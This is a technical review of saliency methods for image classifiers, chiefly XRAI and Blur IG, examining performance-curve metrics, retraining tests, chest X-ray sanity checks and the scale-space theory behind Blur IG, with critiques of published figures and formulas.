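Kapishnikov and colleagues write in the caption to their plot of the curves that XRAI outperforms all other methods. On ResNet50-V2, however, Grad-CAM has a higher SIC than XRAI, at 0.760 against 0.749. The caption may refer only to the two sets of curves in the plot, which appear to be SIC for Inception and AIC for ResNet50-V2. XRAI leads on both, but by only 0.001 on the second. The table gives no error margins, so it is safer to call XRAI and Grad-CAM level.

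On ResNet50-V2, the edge-detector control has a higher AIC than IG with a black baseline, 0.552 against 0.527. Kapishnikov and colleagues observe that edges do well when one object fills most of the picture, because nearly all the edges then belong to it. Gradient × input scores below the random-order control on the same classifier.

An SIC score means little without the score of a random order on the same network, which is 0.445 for ResNet50-V2 and 0.278 for Inception. A score of 0.5 is therefore weak for ResNet50-V2 but fairly good for Inception.

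Kapishnikov and colleagues consider the test valid because its rankings agree with what people see in the maps and with localization scores. They also suggest using it in place of localization where no outlines exist. Agreement with localization scores is odd evidence of validity, since a test that always agreed with them would share their faults.

### Thin bins and a different axis

Yang and colleagues found that bokeh images are spread very unevenly over the information levels. Few fall in the low bins, so the left end of the curve fluctuates. That end matters because it is where a good map should show that a few pixels are enough.

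One likely reason is that a blurred photograph still takes up some space as a file. If it compresses to 8 percent of the original's size, that photograph can contribute little or nothing below 0.08. *DEX-AR* (2026), which adapts the test to models that answer questions about images, rescales the axis to deal with this. With H for compressed size, its information level is

$$\frac{H(\text{partly restored}) - H(\text{fully obscured})}{H(\text{original}) - H(\text{fully obscured})} ,$$

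which runs from 0 to 1 for every picture. *DEX-AR* obscures the image with a uniform colour, and it replaces accuracy with perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model finds the correct answer.

Yang and colleagues replaced file size with multi-scale structural similarity (MS-SSIM), an established measure of how alike two images look to a person. They computed it between the bokeh image and the original. The images then spread more evenly over the bins, and the curves became much smoother. This makes the measurement less noisy, but the resulting order of methods isn't necessarily more accurate. The axis also now measures resemblance to the photograph instead of the amount of information.

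PIC scores from different papers are hard to compare even when the axis is the same. For ResNet50-V2 and IG with a black baseline, Kapishnikov and colleagues report an AIC of 0.527, while Yang and colleagues report 0.162. The blur, the thresholds and the choice of photographs may all contribute to the gap. For instance, Yang and colleagues kept only photographs that the classifier labelled correctly.

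### When random masks win

Brima and Atemkeng (2024), in *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, applied the test to medical images. They used 3,064 brain MRI slices from 233 patients with three types of tumour, and 19,820 chest X-rays labelled as normal, lung opacity or COVID-19. They trained nine network architectures on each set and applied the saliency methods to the best one, which was InceptionResNetV2 for the MRI slices and Xception for the X-rays. The MRI curves use more than 1,200 data points for AIC and more than 1,300 for SIC.

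| Method | MRI, SIC | X-ray, SIC |
|---|---|---|
| Random mask | 0.705 | 0.683 |
| Guided IG | 0.536 | 0.735 |
| XRAI | 0.574 | 0.610 |
| ScoreCAM | 0.579 | 0.491 |

ScoreCAM is similar to Grad-CAM but weights the network's internal maps by their effect on the score, without using gradients. On the MRI slices, the random mask beat every method. On the X-rays, it lost only to Guided IG and to plain IG, which scored 0.711. Brima and Atemkeng suggest that the random mask may have kept some critical regions by chance, and conclude that SIC is unstable and needs careful interpretation. But chance is a weak explanation for an advantage of 0.126 over more than a thousand samples.

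Their version of the test also measures information differently from the original, which could matter more. For the main results they used the entropy of the image's histogram, meaning how evenly the pixels spread over 256 levels of brightness. A histogram ignores position, so shuffling all the pixels of an X-ray would leave its entropy unchanged but make its compressed file much larger. Using histogram entropy therefore removes the penalty that file size puts on scattered pixels, and a random mask is the most scattered map.

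The AIC results from the same experiments raise a further doubt. On the X-rays, XRAI scored 0.055 and all other methods, including Guided IG, scored 0.000. But an SIC of 0.735 means that a typical bokeh image keeps most of the original label's probability, so many images should be labeled correctly. These results are hard to reconcile unless one of the curves was miscalculated. The study is a good reason to include a random mask in every such comparison, but it is weaker evidence against the file-size version of the test.

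### Does a blurred start favour methods that use blur?

Blur IG follows a photograph from a blurred copy to the sharp original, and a PIC does much the same. The overlap could give Blur IG an advantage, and a simple model shows how. Let the score be a weighted sum of the pixels, with weight w_i for pixel i, and let b_i be the pixel's value in the blurred image. Restoring the pixel changes the score by

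$$w_i\,(x_i - b_i) .$$

If the test counts restored pixels, the best order restores them from the largest of these values to the smallest. The model's gradient with respect to pixel i is w_i everywhere, so every path method gives a pixel its weight times its total change along the path. IG with a black baseline therefore gives w_i x_i. A method that starts from the same blurred image as the test gives exactly w_i(x_i − b_i), so no other method can score higher.

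Suppose two pixels each have a weight of 1. One is in a bright sky, and blurring leaves its value at 0.9. The other is a grey spot on a dark animal, and blurring lowers its value from 0.3 to 0.1. IG with a black baseline attributes 0.9 to the sky pixel and 0.3 to the spot, so it ranks the sky pixel first. But restoring the sky pixel in the blurred image doesn't change the score, while restoring the spot raises it by 0.2.

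Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, make a related argument about linear models. If a test replaces pixels with zeros, IG with a black baseline ranks the pixels in the best order. If it adds random noise to them, the best order depends only on the model's weights, and IG loses its advantage.

For deep networks, the closest evidence comes from SAMP, a path method by Zhang and colleagues that adds pixels to a starting image in order of their estimated effect. On the insertion test with a blurred start, SAMP scored 0.779 when its own path began at black, 0.743 from white and 0.681 from uniform noise. It scored 1.130 from a fourth starting image. (Scores can exceed 1 because they are relative to the score of the full photograph.) The paper's main text describes this fourth image as Gaussian random noise, but the appendix describes it as a Gaussian-blurred image and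 attributes the gain to its match with the test's starting image.

Blur IG itself gained nothing visible in the same study, with 0.712 against 0.725 for IG. Scores for ResNet50-V2 from Yang and colleagues suggest that the starting image is at most part of the story:

| Test | Starting image | Horizontal axis | IG | Guided IG | Blur IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion score | Black | Share of pixels | 0.338 | 0.364 | 0.256 |
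| AIC | Blurred | File size | 0.162 | 0.162 | 0.189 |
| AIC | Blurred | MS-SSIM | 0.225 | 0.239 | 0.209 |

Blur IG moves from last place to first when the test starts from a blurred image instead of a black one. But it drops back to last when the test keeps the blurred start and changes only the axis. Its lead on the usual AIC therefore also depends on file size, perhaps because its maps produce images that compress easily. None of these experiments measures Blur IG while changing only the starting image, so it remains an inference that PICs give Blur IG an advantage.

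Other research confirms that such choices can decide a ranking. *BEE* (2024), which presents a method that adapts its baseline to the metric, reports that explanations score better on SIC with a baseline drawn from a uniform distribution, and better on the insertion score with one drawn from a normal distribution. *BEE* also describes SIC as a curve of the entropy of the softmax output, not the ratio used in the XRAI paper, so "SIC" can refer to different quantities in different papers.

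Picard and colleagues tried 11 ways of filling in removed pixels on a ResNet50. The ranking of methods on the deletion test changed drastically with the fill. The insertion ranking was steadier, but on average about 80 percent of the insertion score came from images that were far from the training data in the network's internal representation. They think the ranking is steadier because of this, since the methods that bring the network back to familiar images fastest do well whatever the fill. They also found that fills that removed more information produced stranger images. Gaussian blur was not among the 11. It keeps the colours and rough layout of a scene, so it probably belongs with the fills that remove less information, which leave the classifier some usable evidence before the map is used to restore any pixels.

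### Retraining the classifier on altered images

Computing a PIC involves running the network on partly blurred images, which differ from the ones it was trained on. A low score may mean that important pixels are missing, or only that the image is unlike the training images. Sara Hooker and colleagues tried to separate these two causes in 2019 with a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The test deletes the highest-ranked pixels from every image in the data set, retrains the network on the altered images and measures how far its accuracy drops. For many popular methods, accuracy dropped no further than it did when pixels were deleted at random.

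*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) argues that this verdict is misleading. ROAR removes the pixels with the most positive attributions first, so pixels with strongly negative attributions stay in the picture. These often lie on the object too, because they count as evidence for a rival label. In a photograph of a kite, they leave enough of the object visible for a retrained network to recognise it. Accuracy therefore stays high, which makes the explanation look worse than it is.

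Their remedy is to keep the highest-ranked pixels, remove the rest and retrain. One version retrains only the network's final classification layer, which they estimate is about 100 times faster than full retraining. On three small data sets, with 90 percent of the pixels removed, IG outperformed the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Under ROAR, all three methods had looked worse than random.

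On ImageNet, Cai and colleagues measured the gap in accuracy between keeping and removing the highest-ranked pixels, summed over several removal rates. IG had a gap of 21.50 on ResNet50 but only 3.31 on SwinT, a transformer network, which was almost indistinguishable from random. A version of IG that adds noise to the points on the path reached about 30 on both networks. They suspect that IG's straight path explains its weaker results, either because the path crosses a long stretch where the network's score is flat or because the effects of interacting pixels cancel out along it.

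Retraining does not remove the fill's influence. Cai and colleagues use the same baseline to define a missing pixel in the test and in IG, and they expect IG to win partly for that reason. They take its win as a sign that the test works. Their comparison did not include XRAI, Blur IG or Guided IG.

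## XRAI tested by others: chest X-rays and phone screens

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) compared XRAI with seven other saliency methods on chest X-rays. Most of the researchers worked at Massachusetts General Hospital, and the team included Julius Adebayo, who had led the 2018 work on weight randomization. XRAI marked the diseased area better than the other seven methods, but it failed the test of whether its maps depend on what the network has learned.

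### Four tests on two lung conditions

Arun and colleagues used two public collections. One has 10,675 chest X-rays and outlines of pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The other has 14,863 chest X-rays and boxes around signs of pneumonia. For each condition, they trained two classifiers, InceptionV3 and DenseNet121, on about 80 percent of the images, using only yes-or-no labels and not the outlines or boxes. On the test images, the classifiers separated sick from healthy patients with AUCs between 0.889 and 0.936.

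The study evaluated each saliency method on four criteria. It measured the similarity of two maps with SSIM, a score that is based on brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images.

| Criterion | Question | Low comparison point | High comparison point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | Does the map mark the diseased area? | The average of all outlines or boxes in the training and validation images | A network trained to locate the disease |
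| Weight randomization | Does the map change when random weights replace the learned ones? | The similarity of maps for different X-rays | None |
| Repeatability | Do two separately trained networks of one design give similar maps? | SSIM of 0.5 | Two separately trained localization networks |
| Reproducibility | Do networks of two designs give similar maps? | SSIM of 0.5 | Two separately trained localization networks |

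To measure utility, Arun and colleagues used the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), because diseased areas are small. If 100 of 10,000 pixels are diseased and they are spread evenly among a map's 1,000 highest-ranked pixels, the AUC is about 0.95, since nearly all healthy pixels rank lower. But only one in ten of those 1,000 pixels is diseased, so the AUPRC is about 0.1.

| Map | Pneumothorax, AUPRC | Pneumonia, AUPRC |
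|---|---|---|
| Localization network | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| IG with smoothing (lowest of the eight) | 0.024 | 0.160 |

The average mask is the same for every patient and uses neither the X-ray nor the classifier. Only XRAI did significantly better than this mask, and it did so for both conditions. Its pneumothorax results varied widely from image to image, with a mean of 0.224 and a standard deviation of 0.240. On plain AUC, its lead over the mask for pneumonia almost disappeared, at 0.890 against 0.886.

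The localization networks had an advantage because they had trained on the outlines and boxes. Clinical researchers were using saliency maps to locate disease, and Arun and colleagues included these networks to show that a network trained for that job does it better. The scores are less useful for judging whether a map is faithful to its classifier, because the classifier may rely on signs outside the outline, such as a chest tube in a patient with a pneumothorax.

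### The weight-randomization test

To test whether the maps depend on the model, Arun and colleagues replaced the weights of InceptionV3 with random numbers, layer by layer, from the output back to the input. By the end the network performed no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.5. They then compared the randomized network's maps with the original ones.

A method passed if this similarity fell below the average similarity of 50 random pairs of maps from the trained network, each pair taken from two different X-rays. The idea is that erasing everything the network learned should change a map at least as much as switching to another patient.

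| Method | Pneumothorax, SSIM after randomization | Threshold | Pneumonia, SSIM after randomization | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.814 | 0.631 | 0.723 | 0.646 |
| IG | 0.306 | 0.239 | 0.230 | 0.212 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 | 0.435 | 0.369 | 0.542 |

XRAI and IG were the only methods that failed on both collections. Grad-CAM passed on both, though by just 0.005 for pneumothorax.

Kapishnikov and colleagues had argued that XRAI must depend on the model because it is built on IG, which does. The X-ray results weaken both parts of this argument. IG failed even though the study kept the signs of the attributions, as Sundararajan and Taly had done when they found no correlation on handwritten digits. They measured rank correlation rather than SSIM, so the two findings can both be right. XRAI exceeded its threshold by more than IG did (0.183 and 0.077, against 0.067 and 0.018), so the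 steps that turn pixels into regions may add similarity.

The segmentation is the likely cause, although the study did not test this. The maps of the trained and the randomized network consist of the same segments. Segment size could matter too. If pixel attributions were independent random numbers, the average over a segment of 225 pixels would vary ten times as much as the average over 22,500 pixels. Small segments would tend to rank near the top or bottom and large ones near the middle, whatever the network's weights. Running XRAI's region steps on shuffled attributions would show how much similarity the segments produce by themselves.

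For both conditions, XRAI located the disease significantly better with trained weights than with random ones, so its maps carry some of what the network learned. Arun and colleagues therefore go too far in describing the maps as invariant to the trained parameters. For IG on pneumonia, random weights made no significant difference to localization.

The same group had found less dependence in a shorter study of the pneumonia images, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020). They measured overlap with the boxes by the Dice score, which is F1 applied to pixels. XRAI's score did not fall significantly when they randomized the weights, or when they randomly flipped the training labels and retrained the network. The label test is useful because Kapishnikov and colleagues had run theirs on IG, not on XRAI itself.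 The two X-ray studies differ on whether random weights harm XRAI's localization, perhaps because Dice, unlike AUPRC, depends on a cut-off.

### What is a repeatable map worth?

XRAI was the most repeatable of the eight methods, with an SSIM of 0.643 for pneumothorax and 0.836 for pneumonia. The pneumonia score was higher than the localization network's 0.802. Arun and colleagues think that merging small regions into larger ones evens out the differences between trained networks. If the shared segments also explain the failed randomization test, some of this repeatability does not come from what the networks learned.

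Setting the study's similarity figures for XRAI side by side gives a rough check:

| Maps compared | Pneumothorax, SSIM | Pneumonia, SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Two different X-rays, one trained network | 0.631 | 0.646 |
| Same X-ray, trained and randomized weights | 0.814 | 0.723 |
| Same X-ray, two trained networks of one design | 0.643 | 0.836 |
| Same X-ray, trained networks of two designs | 0.487 | 0.754 |

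For pneumothorax, a trained network's maps looked more like those of its randomized copy than like those of a second trained network. Two trained networks' maps for the same patient were hardly more alike than one network's maps for two different patients. XRAI scored above the study's low comparison point of 0.5, but these results suggest that 0.5 is too easy for maps made of large patches to reach.

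The pneumonia figures are more encouraging. Agreement between two trained networks was 0.113 higher than between a trained network and a randomized one, and the difference may reflect something that both trained networks had learned. The figures come from separate experiments, so small differences mean little. All maps of one X-ray use the same segments, so shared segments alone can't explain why one pair of networks agrees more closely than another.

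The average mask would score a perfect 1 for repeatability, because it never changes. The similarity between trained and randomized networks would be a better baseline than 0.5, and XRAI exceeds it for only one of the two conditions.

Researchers have continued to use XRAI on chest X-rays. *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, a paper on tuberculosis screening of immigrants and refugees bound for the United States, shows XRAI and Grad-CAM maps side by side for ten X-rays. The two generally mark similar regions, with occasional differences in extent and severity. Showing both is a sensible precaution because Grad-CAM passed the randomization test on X-rays.

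### Explaining which buttons look tappable

Schoop, Chen and colleagues (2022) also tested XRAI with people who might use its maps at work. In *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis*, they built a tool that predicts whether people will think they can tap a given element of a phone screen. The team came from the University of California, Berkeley, and Google Research, where XRAI was developed, so the test was not fully independent.

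They asked crowdworkers about 18,667 elements on 3,218 Android screens, with five people judging each element. All five agreed on 44 percent of the elements and split three to two on 24 percent. They then trained a ResNet-18 network to predict the judgments from the screenshot and a mask marking the element. At a cut-off of 50 percent, its precision was 92 percent and its recall 80 percent.

A probability alone doesn't tell a designer what to change, so Schoop and colleagues wanted to show which other parts of the screen had influenced the prediction. They chose XRAI because people find maps of regions easier to interpret than maps of pixels. The method also suits phone screens because an app's code often gives the bounding box of every button, icon and text field. They used these boxes in place of the colour-based segments. This removed the noise of automatic segmentation, but the boxes,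 like the segments, are independent of the network.

The maps often highlighted the element itself. For a "Dismiss" button that the network rated 99 percent likely to be tappable, most of the attribution was on the button. For a price in a finance app, rated 36 percent likely, the map also strongly highlighted the text of a navigation tab. Schoop and colleagues call this an anomaly and suggest that text below tabs may vary in how tappable it looks. The map isn't enough to determine whether the network uses the tab.

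They showed the tool to professional designers with an average of 11 years' experience and analysed feedback from 13. Eleven thought the system was accurate, and at least five liked a separate feature that retrieves similar screens with the opposite prediction. The heatmap was less popular, with two designers calling it useful and four finding it confusing or wanting better instructions. One wrote that it "definitely needs some mental shift to understand", and others asked for reasons or for direct suggestions, such as more colour contrast. These counts are only a rough guide because there were so few people and the questions were open-ended.

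Schoop and colleagues list several limits:

- A highlighted region need not look tappable. It is a region that influenced the prediction for the selected element, which may be elsewhere on the screen.
- Attribution values from different screens are not comparable. The top region on one screen may have mattered far less than the top region on another.
- Summing over regions can hide detail. On one login screen, the map did not distinguish a picture from the card around it, possibly because the app defines them as a single element.

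They also suggest that if a designer removed highly attributed text near a button, the network would probably stop classifying the button as tappable. XRAI doesn't support that prediction, because a region can receive a high attribution even if removing it changes nothing. A designer could test the prediction by deleting the text and running the network again.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Aksoy's skin-lesion comparison, in which XRAI came first of seven methods, is the most informative of the recent tests because it reports scores by cut-off and by lesion size. At a cut-off of 0.3, XRAI overlapped the lesion outline more than LIME did (0.278 against 0.157), but at 0.7 LIME was slightly ahead (0.157 against 0.148). Averaged over all cut-offs, XRAI's lead is far too large to be due to chance.

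Aksoy's comparison has no control like the average mask, but the reported lesion sizes allow a rough substitute. If a map marks the whole picture, its overlap with the outline is equal to the lesion's share of the picture's area. Over Aksoy's range of cut-offs, such a map would score 0.9 times that share.

| Lesion size | Share of the picture | Score for marking everything | XRAI | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
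| Small | Up to 7 percent | At most 0.06 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
| Medium | 7 to 14 percent | 0.06 to 0.13 | 0.160 | 0.052 |
| Large | 14 percent or more | At least 0.13 | 0.254 | 0.087 |

XRAI beats this trivial map on small and medium lesions. Its highest score, on large lesions, is harder to interpret, because marking the whole picture would already score 0.27 on a lesion that fills 30 percent of it. Plain IG, Blur IG (0.096) and Guided IG (0.121) all score below the trivial map on large lesions. The comparison did not include a weight-randomization test, so it can't show whether XRAI's lead came from the classifier or from segments that follow the lesion's edge. In Brima and Atemkeng's tests on brain scans, XRAI had the second-highest AIC, but its 0.033 was far below ScoreCAM's 0.084.

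Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Images*, compared maps with human judgment rather than with outlines. They showed 52 AI-generated pictures to 100 people, who marked one or two points in each that looked artificial. They then measured how closely these points matched the maps that 16 methods, including XRAI, produced for networks that detect such pictures. The best method varied with the detector and the type of picture. XRAI's maps resembled both those of the IG family and the smoother ones of the Grad-CAM family, as one would expect, since XRAI spreads IG's attributions over regions.

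Poletti and colleagues measured only whether a map makes sense to people. They did not test its faithfulness to the detector, arguing that the original papers had thoroughly established this for each method. The chest X-ray tests cast doubt on that claim for XRAI.

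## Blur IG: following the image from blurred to sharp

Unlike XRAI, Blur IG replaces the straight path of IG. It starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph, sharpens it in small steps and adds up the gradients along the way. Xu and colleagues chose this path because blurring mostly removes detail, whereas other paths can pass through images with features that the photograph lacks.

### Paths that add features

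Attribution methods change the input or the network's internal state and measure how the score responds. If the change only removes a feature, the fall in the score shows how much the network relied on it. But a change that also adds a feature may move the score because the network has detected the new feature.

With a noise baseline, the image halfway along the straight path is an even mix of the photograph and the noise, so it contains thousands of bright and dark specks that are not in the photograph. The gradients there depend on the specks as well as on the object.

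Xu and colleagues rule out such paths with a condition from scale-space theory, which studies how an image changes under increasing blur. Under this condition, called causality, a local maximum of brightness must not get brighter as the blur increases, and a local minimum must not get darker. Their example is a row of pixels with brightness x² + 1, which has a single minimum of 1 at x = 0.

| Change to the row | Result | Value at the dip | Causality |
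|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur with variance v | x² + 1 + v | Rises from 1 to 1 + v | Holds |
| Fading towards black by a share t | (1 − t)(x² + 1) | Falls from 1 to 1 − t | Fails |
| Mixing in random noise | An irregular curve | New dips and peaks appear | Fails |

Xu and colleagues accept that fading to black satisfies a weaker version of the condition, because it creates no new dips or peaks. Their example also shows that a darker dip isn't necessarily more visible. Fading to black darkens the dip but also makes it shallower, because the difference in brightness between x = 0 and x = 1 falls from 1 to 1 − t. The blur keeps that difference at exactly 1. Causality is therefore a strong argument against noise baselines but a much weaker one against black baselines, whose main fault is that they give black pixels no attribution.

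### Why the blur is Gaussian

A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, and the set of weights is its kernel. Xu and colleagues cite a theorem that only the Gaussian, or bell-shaped, kernel satisfies four conditions together:

- The kernel is symmetric, so it treats horizontal and vertical directions alike.
- Two blurs in a row equal one larger blur of the same type. For a Gaussian the variances add up, so a blur with a standard deviation σ of 3 pixels followed by one with σ = 4 equals a single blur with σ = 5.
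- The result changes continuously with the amount of blur.
- Causality holds.

A box blur, which gives equal weight to every pixel in a square, fails the second condition. Two box blurs in a row give the central pixels more weight than the outer ones, which is no longer a box blur. (The theorem justifies the blur, not the use of path methods. For that, Xu and colleagues rely on a separate uniqueness proposition, which is wrong as stated because an average of two path methods satisfies the same axioms.)

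For photographs, the theorem guarantees less than the Blur IG paper suggests when it describes the path as free of artifacts. Lindeberg (2023), in *Discrete approximations of Gaussian smoothing and Gaussian derivatives*, explains that a Gaussian blur never increases the number of maxima and minima in a one-dimensional signal, but that in two or more dimensions the guarantee is only that existing ones don't get stronger. A cosmology paper, *When do cosmic peaks, filaments or walls merge?* (2020), proves that Gaussian smoothing can create new peaks in more than one dimension.

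A blurred path can contain a bright spot that the photograph does not have. If we treat brightness as height, an image might contain a low, broad hill joined to a high mountain by a narrow ridge that climbs all the way. The hill is not a peak, because the ridge leads uphill from it. Blurring wears down the narrow ridge faster than the broad hill, which leaves a dip between the hill and the mountain and makes the hill a separate peak. The extra bright spot probably matters little compared with the specks that a noise baseline adds.

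The pixel grid weakens the guarantee further. Software often takes the values of the Gaussian curve at whole pixels and uses them as weights. Lindeberg explains that even in a one-dimensional signal, these weights can add extrema between one level of blur and the next, although they never add any relative to the original. They also become inaccurate when σ is below about 0.75. At σ = 0.3, the weights of a two-dimensional kernel add up to about 1.8, so the image would be far too bright unless the software rescaled them. The exact kernel for pixel grids uses Bessel functions in place of the Gaussian curve.

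### The integral and its sum

Let z be the photograph and L(x, y, α) the value of pixel (x, y) after blurring. The parameter α sets the amount of blur:

$$L(x,y,\alpha) = \sum_{m,\,n} w_{mn}\, z(x-m,\,y-n), \qquad w_{mn} = \frac{1}{\pi\alpha}\exp\!\left(-\frac{m^2+n^2}{\alpha}\right) .$$

Here m and n are the horizontal and vertical distances to a neighbouring pixel, and w_mn is its weight, which is largest for nearby pixels. The paper prints x² + y² in the exponent, but it should be m² + n². As printed, the formula would give every pixel in the image the same weight in the sum, regardless of distance.

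The variance of the Gaussian is α/2, although the paper also calls α itself the variance. A Gaussian with variance σ² has the exponent −(m² + n²)/(2σ²), so α equals 2σ². A blur with σ = 3 has an α of 18, and one with σ = 6 has an α of 72.

Blur IG applies the general formula for path methods to this sequence of images:

$$\mathrm{BlurIG}(x,y) = \int_{\infty}^{0} \frac{\partial F\big(L(\alpha)\big)}{\partial L(x,y,\alpha)}\;\frac{\partial L(x,y,\alpha)}{\partial \alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

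The first factor is the gradient of the score for that pixel in the blurred image, and the second is the rate at which the pixel changes with α. A computer stops at a largest value, α_max, and uses s steps:

$$\mathrm{BlurIG}(x,y) \approx -\frac{\alpha_{\max}}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} \frac{\partial F\big(L(\alpha_i)\big)}{\partial L(x,y,\alpha_i)}\;\frac{\partial L(x,y,\alpha_i)}{\partial \alpha}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{i\,\alpha_{\max}}{s} .$$

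The minus sign is needed because the path runs from large α to small α. The printed sum leaves it out, which would reverse the sign of every attribution. Equal steps in α also produce very unequal steps in σ, with few at light blur.

A two-pixel picture shows how Blur IG handles dark areas. Let the first pixel be white (1) and the second black (0), and let the model measure contrast, F = x₁ − x₂. With a black baseline, IG attributes 1 to the white pixel and 0 to the black pixel. Blur IG starts from the fully blurred picture, where both pixels are 0.5 and F is 0. As the picture sharpens, the white pixel rises by 0.5 and the black pixel falls by 0.5. The gradient for the black pixel is −1, so its attribution is +0.5, the same as the white pixel's. Blur IG can therefore credit the black pixels of a beetle, at least where they border something brighter.

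### Splitting the attribution by scale

Under a Gaussian blur, pixel values spread out in the same way as heat:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha} = \frac{1}{4}\nabla^2 L .$$

The symbol ∇²L stands for the Laplacian, which on a pixel grid is roughly the sum of the four neighbours minus four times the pixel. It is positive for a pixel that is darker than its surroundings, so the blur brightens that pixel. Lindeberg writes the equation with a factor of ½ per unit of variance. The variance here is α/2, so the factor becomes ¼, which confirms the corrected reading of α.

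Substituting this into the integral gives

$$\mathrm{BlurIG} = \frac{1}{4}\int_{\infty}^{0} \frac{\partial F}{\partial L}\cdot \nabla^2 L \; d\alpha .$$

At each level of blur, a pixel's attribution depends on the product of the gradient, which shows where the network is sensitive, and the Laplacian, which shows which details are returning. The Laplacian of a blurred image is large around edges of about the same size as the blur and small everywhere else. Stripes that repeat every 4 pixels lose half their contrast at σ = 0.75, and stripes that repeat every 40 pixels lose half at σ = 7.5, so the broad stripes return much earlier as the image sharpens.

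A user can stop the sum at any point and see what has contributed so far. Xu and colleagues did this for a photograph of a jackfruit, using the Inception-ResNet-v2 classifier. At heavy blur, the attribution came from the fruit's stem and overall shape, while at light blur it came from the spiky skin.

"Attribution in Scale and Space" also compares two classes of ImageNet photographs. Most of the attribution arose as the blur fell from σ = 6 to σ = 3 for "steel arch bridge", and from σ = 3 to σ = 0 for "maltese dog". The paper argues that object size doesn't explain the difference, because dogs and bridges fill a similar part of the picture in ImageNet. It suggests instead that telling one breed of dog from another takes fine detail. If so, the result depends on the list of labels as well as on the animal, since a network that only had to answer "dog" might have done so at a heavier blur.

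This kind of scale profile can be computed without Blur IG or any gradients, by running the classifier on a series of blurred copies of the image. By completeness, the attributions of all pixels between two levels of blur add up to the difference between the scores of those two blurred images. Blur IG adds a map for each level, which shows where in the image the evidence appeared.

### Violins and music

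The method also works on sound if the network's input is a spectrogram, a picture with time along one axis and frequency along the other. Xu and colleagues tested a network that recognises 635 types of sound. As they blurred a violin recording, the network's prediction changed from violin to synthesizer, then to singing bowl, sine wave and finally silence. They take this as a sign that the path is natural, since each sound is smoother than the one before.

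The network had labelled the recording both "music" and "violin", but the evidence for the two labels differed. In the maps for "violin", the higher half of the frequencies contributed positively and the lower half negatively, in a ratio of about 19 to −1. The maps for "music" showed the reverse, with positive contributions from the low frequencies. The pattern also appeared when seven violin samples were combined.

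The paper gives a ratio of −33 to 1 for "music". If this ratio, like the first, lists high frequencies before low, the attributions would have a negative total, and the recording would have scored lower for "music" than its fully blurred version. That seems unlikely because the fully blurred version is silent, so the two numbers may be in the opposite order.

This result does not rely on the scale dimension of Blur IG, although Xu and colleagues present it as a benefit of inspecting frequency. Frequency is already an axis of the spectrogram, so any method that assigns attributions to its pixels could show whether those attributions lie in the high-frequency or low-frequency half. Xu and colleagues did not run plain IG on the same recordings, so it is unclear whether the blurred path was needed to find the difference.

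### Does Blur IG remove the baseline?

Xu and colleagues list the absence of a baseline parameter as one of the method's main advantages. This is nearly right in the ideal version, where unlimited blur turns the photograph into a single uniform colour, roughly its average, so the user has no colour to choose. That uniform image is still a baseline, since the attributions add up to the photograph's score minus the uniform image's score.

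In practice the blur has to stop at some maximum, α_max. Xu and colleagues say that α_max should be large enough for the blurred image to contain no information, but they leave the user to decide when that is so. If the path in their steel arch bridge example began at σ = 3, the starting image would already contain most of the evidence the network uses, and Blur IG would explain only the rest.

Later users have had to set this value. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, ran Blur IG with a maximum σ of 35. Users of Google Cloud's explanation service can set a maximum σ in *BlurBaselineConfig*; if they don't, the service uses a black baseline. Google Cloud attributes the idea to Blur IG, but its service follows a straight line from the blurred image to the photograph. A pixel that has the same value in both images gets no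 attribution on the straight line, but it can get some on the blur path, because its value may rise and fall along the way.

An experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that the starting image may matter more than the path. They measured DiffID, the insertion score minus the deletion score, on ImageNet photographs with a ResNet18 classifier. Plain IG scored 0.156 from a black baseline, 0.272 from one filled with average colours and 0.304 from a blurred copy. Blur IG scored 0.312 on the same classifier in their main comparison, so a straight path from a blurred image achieved nearly all of the improvement over the black baseline. This evidence is only suggestive, because the figures come from two separate runs and both insertion and deletion depend on how the test fills in missing pixels. Still, comparing Blur IG with IG from a black baseline cannot show that gradual deblurring causes the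 improvement.

### Are the images on the path more natural?

Xu and colleagues tried to test whether their path passes through more natural images. They took 50 correctly classified photographs from each of 100 ImageNet classes. For each photograph, they followed the path towards the sharp image and recorded the last wrong label before the network predicted the right one. They reasoned that a person should find this label plausible if the path is natural.

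"Attribution in Scale and Space" measures plausibility with WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree. The distance between two labels is the total number of steps from each of them up to their nearest shared ancestor, so two dog breeds under the same parent are 2 apart. The average distance was 8.59 for Blur IG and 9.17 for IG with a noise baseline. The paper reports that Blur IG also did better than IG with a black baseline, but gives no figure.

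Xu and colleagues then tested whether the true difference was greater than 0.25, a value they give no reason for choosing. The t value was 1.674, just above the threshold of 1.660 for significance at the 5 percent level. The published numbers imply a standard error of about 0.197, so the result would not have been significant if they had tested for a difference greater than 0.26. The usual test, of whether there is any difference at all, would have given a t value of about 2.9. The data therefore support the existence of a difference but give little evidence that it is large, and the observed gap of 0.58 steps is small when both averages are close to 9.

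WordNet distance is also a doubtful measure for images. For lemons, the most common last wrong label was "ping-pong ball" with Blur IG and "jackfruit" with IG. Jackfruit is closer to lemon in the WordNet tree because both are fruits, and IG had the lower average distance for this class. But a blurred lemon looks like a ping-pong ball, and visual resemblance seems a better sign of a natural image than shared biology. For the junco, a small bird, the most common such label with IG was "stingray", which is far from a junco in both appearance and biology.

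### Scores on photographs and retinas

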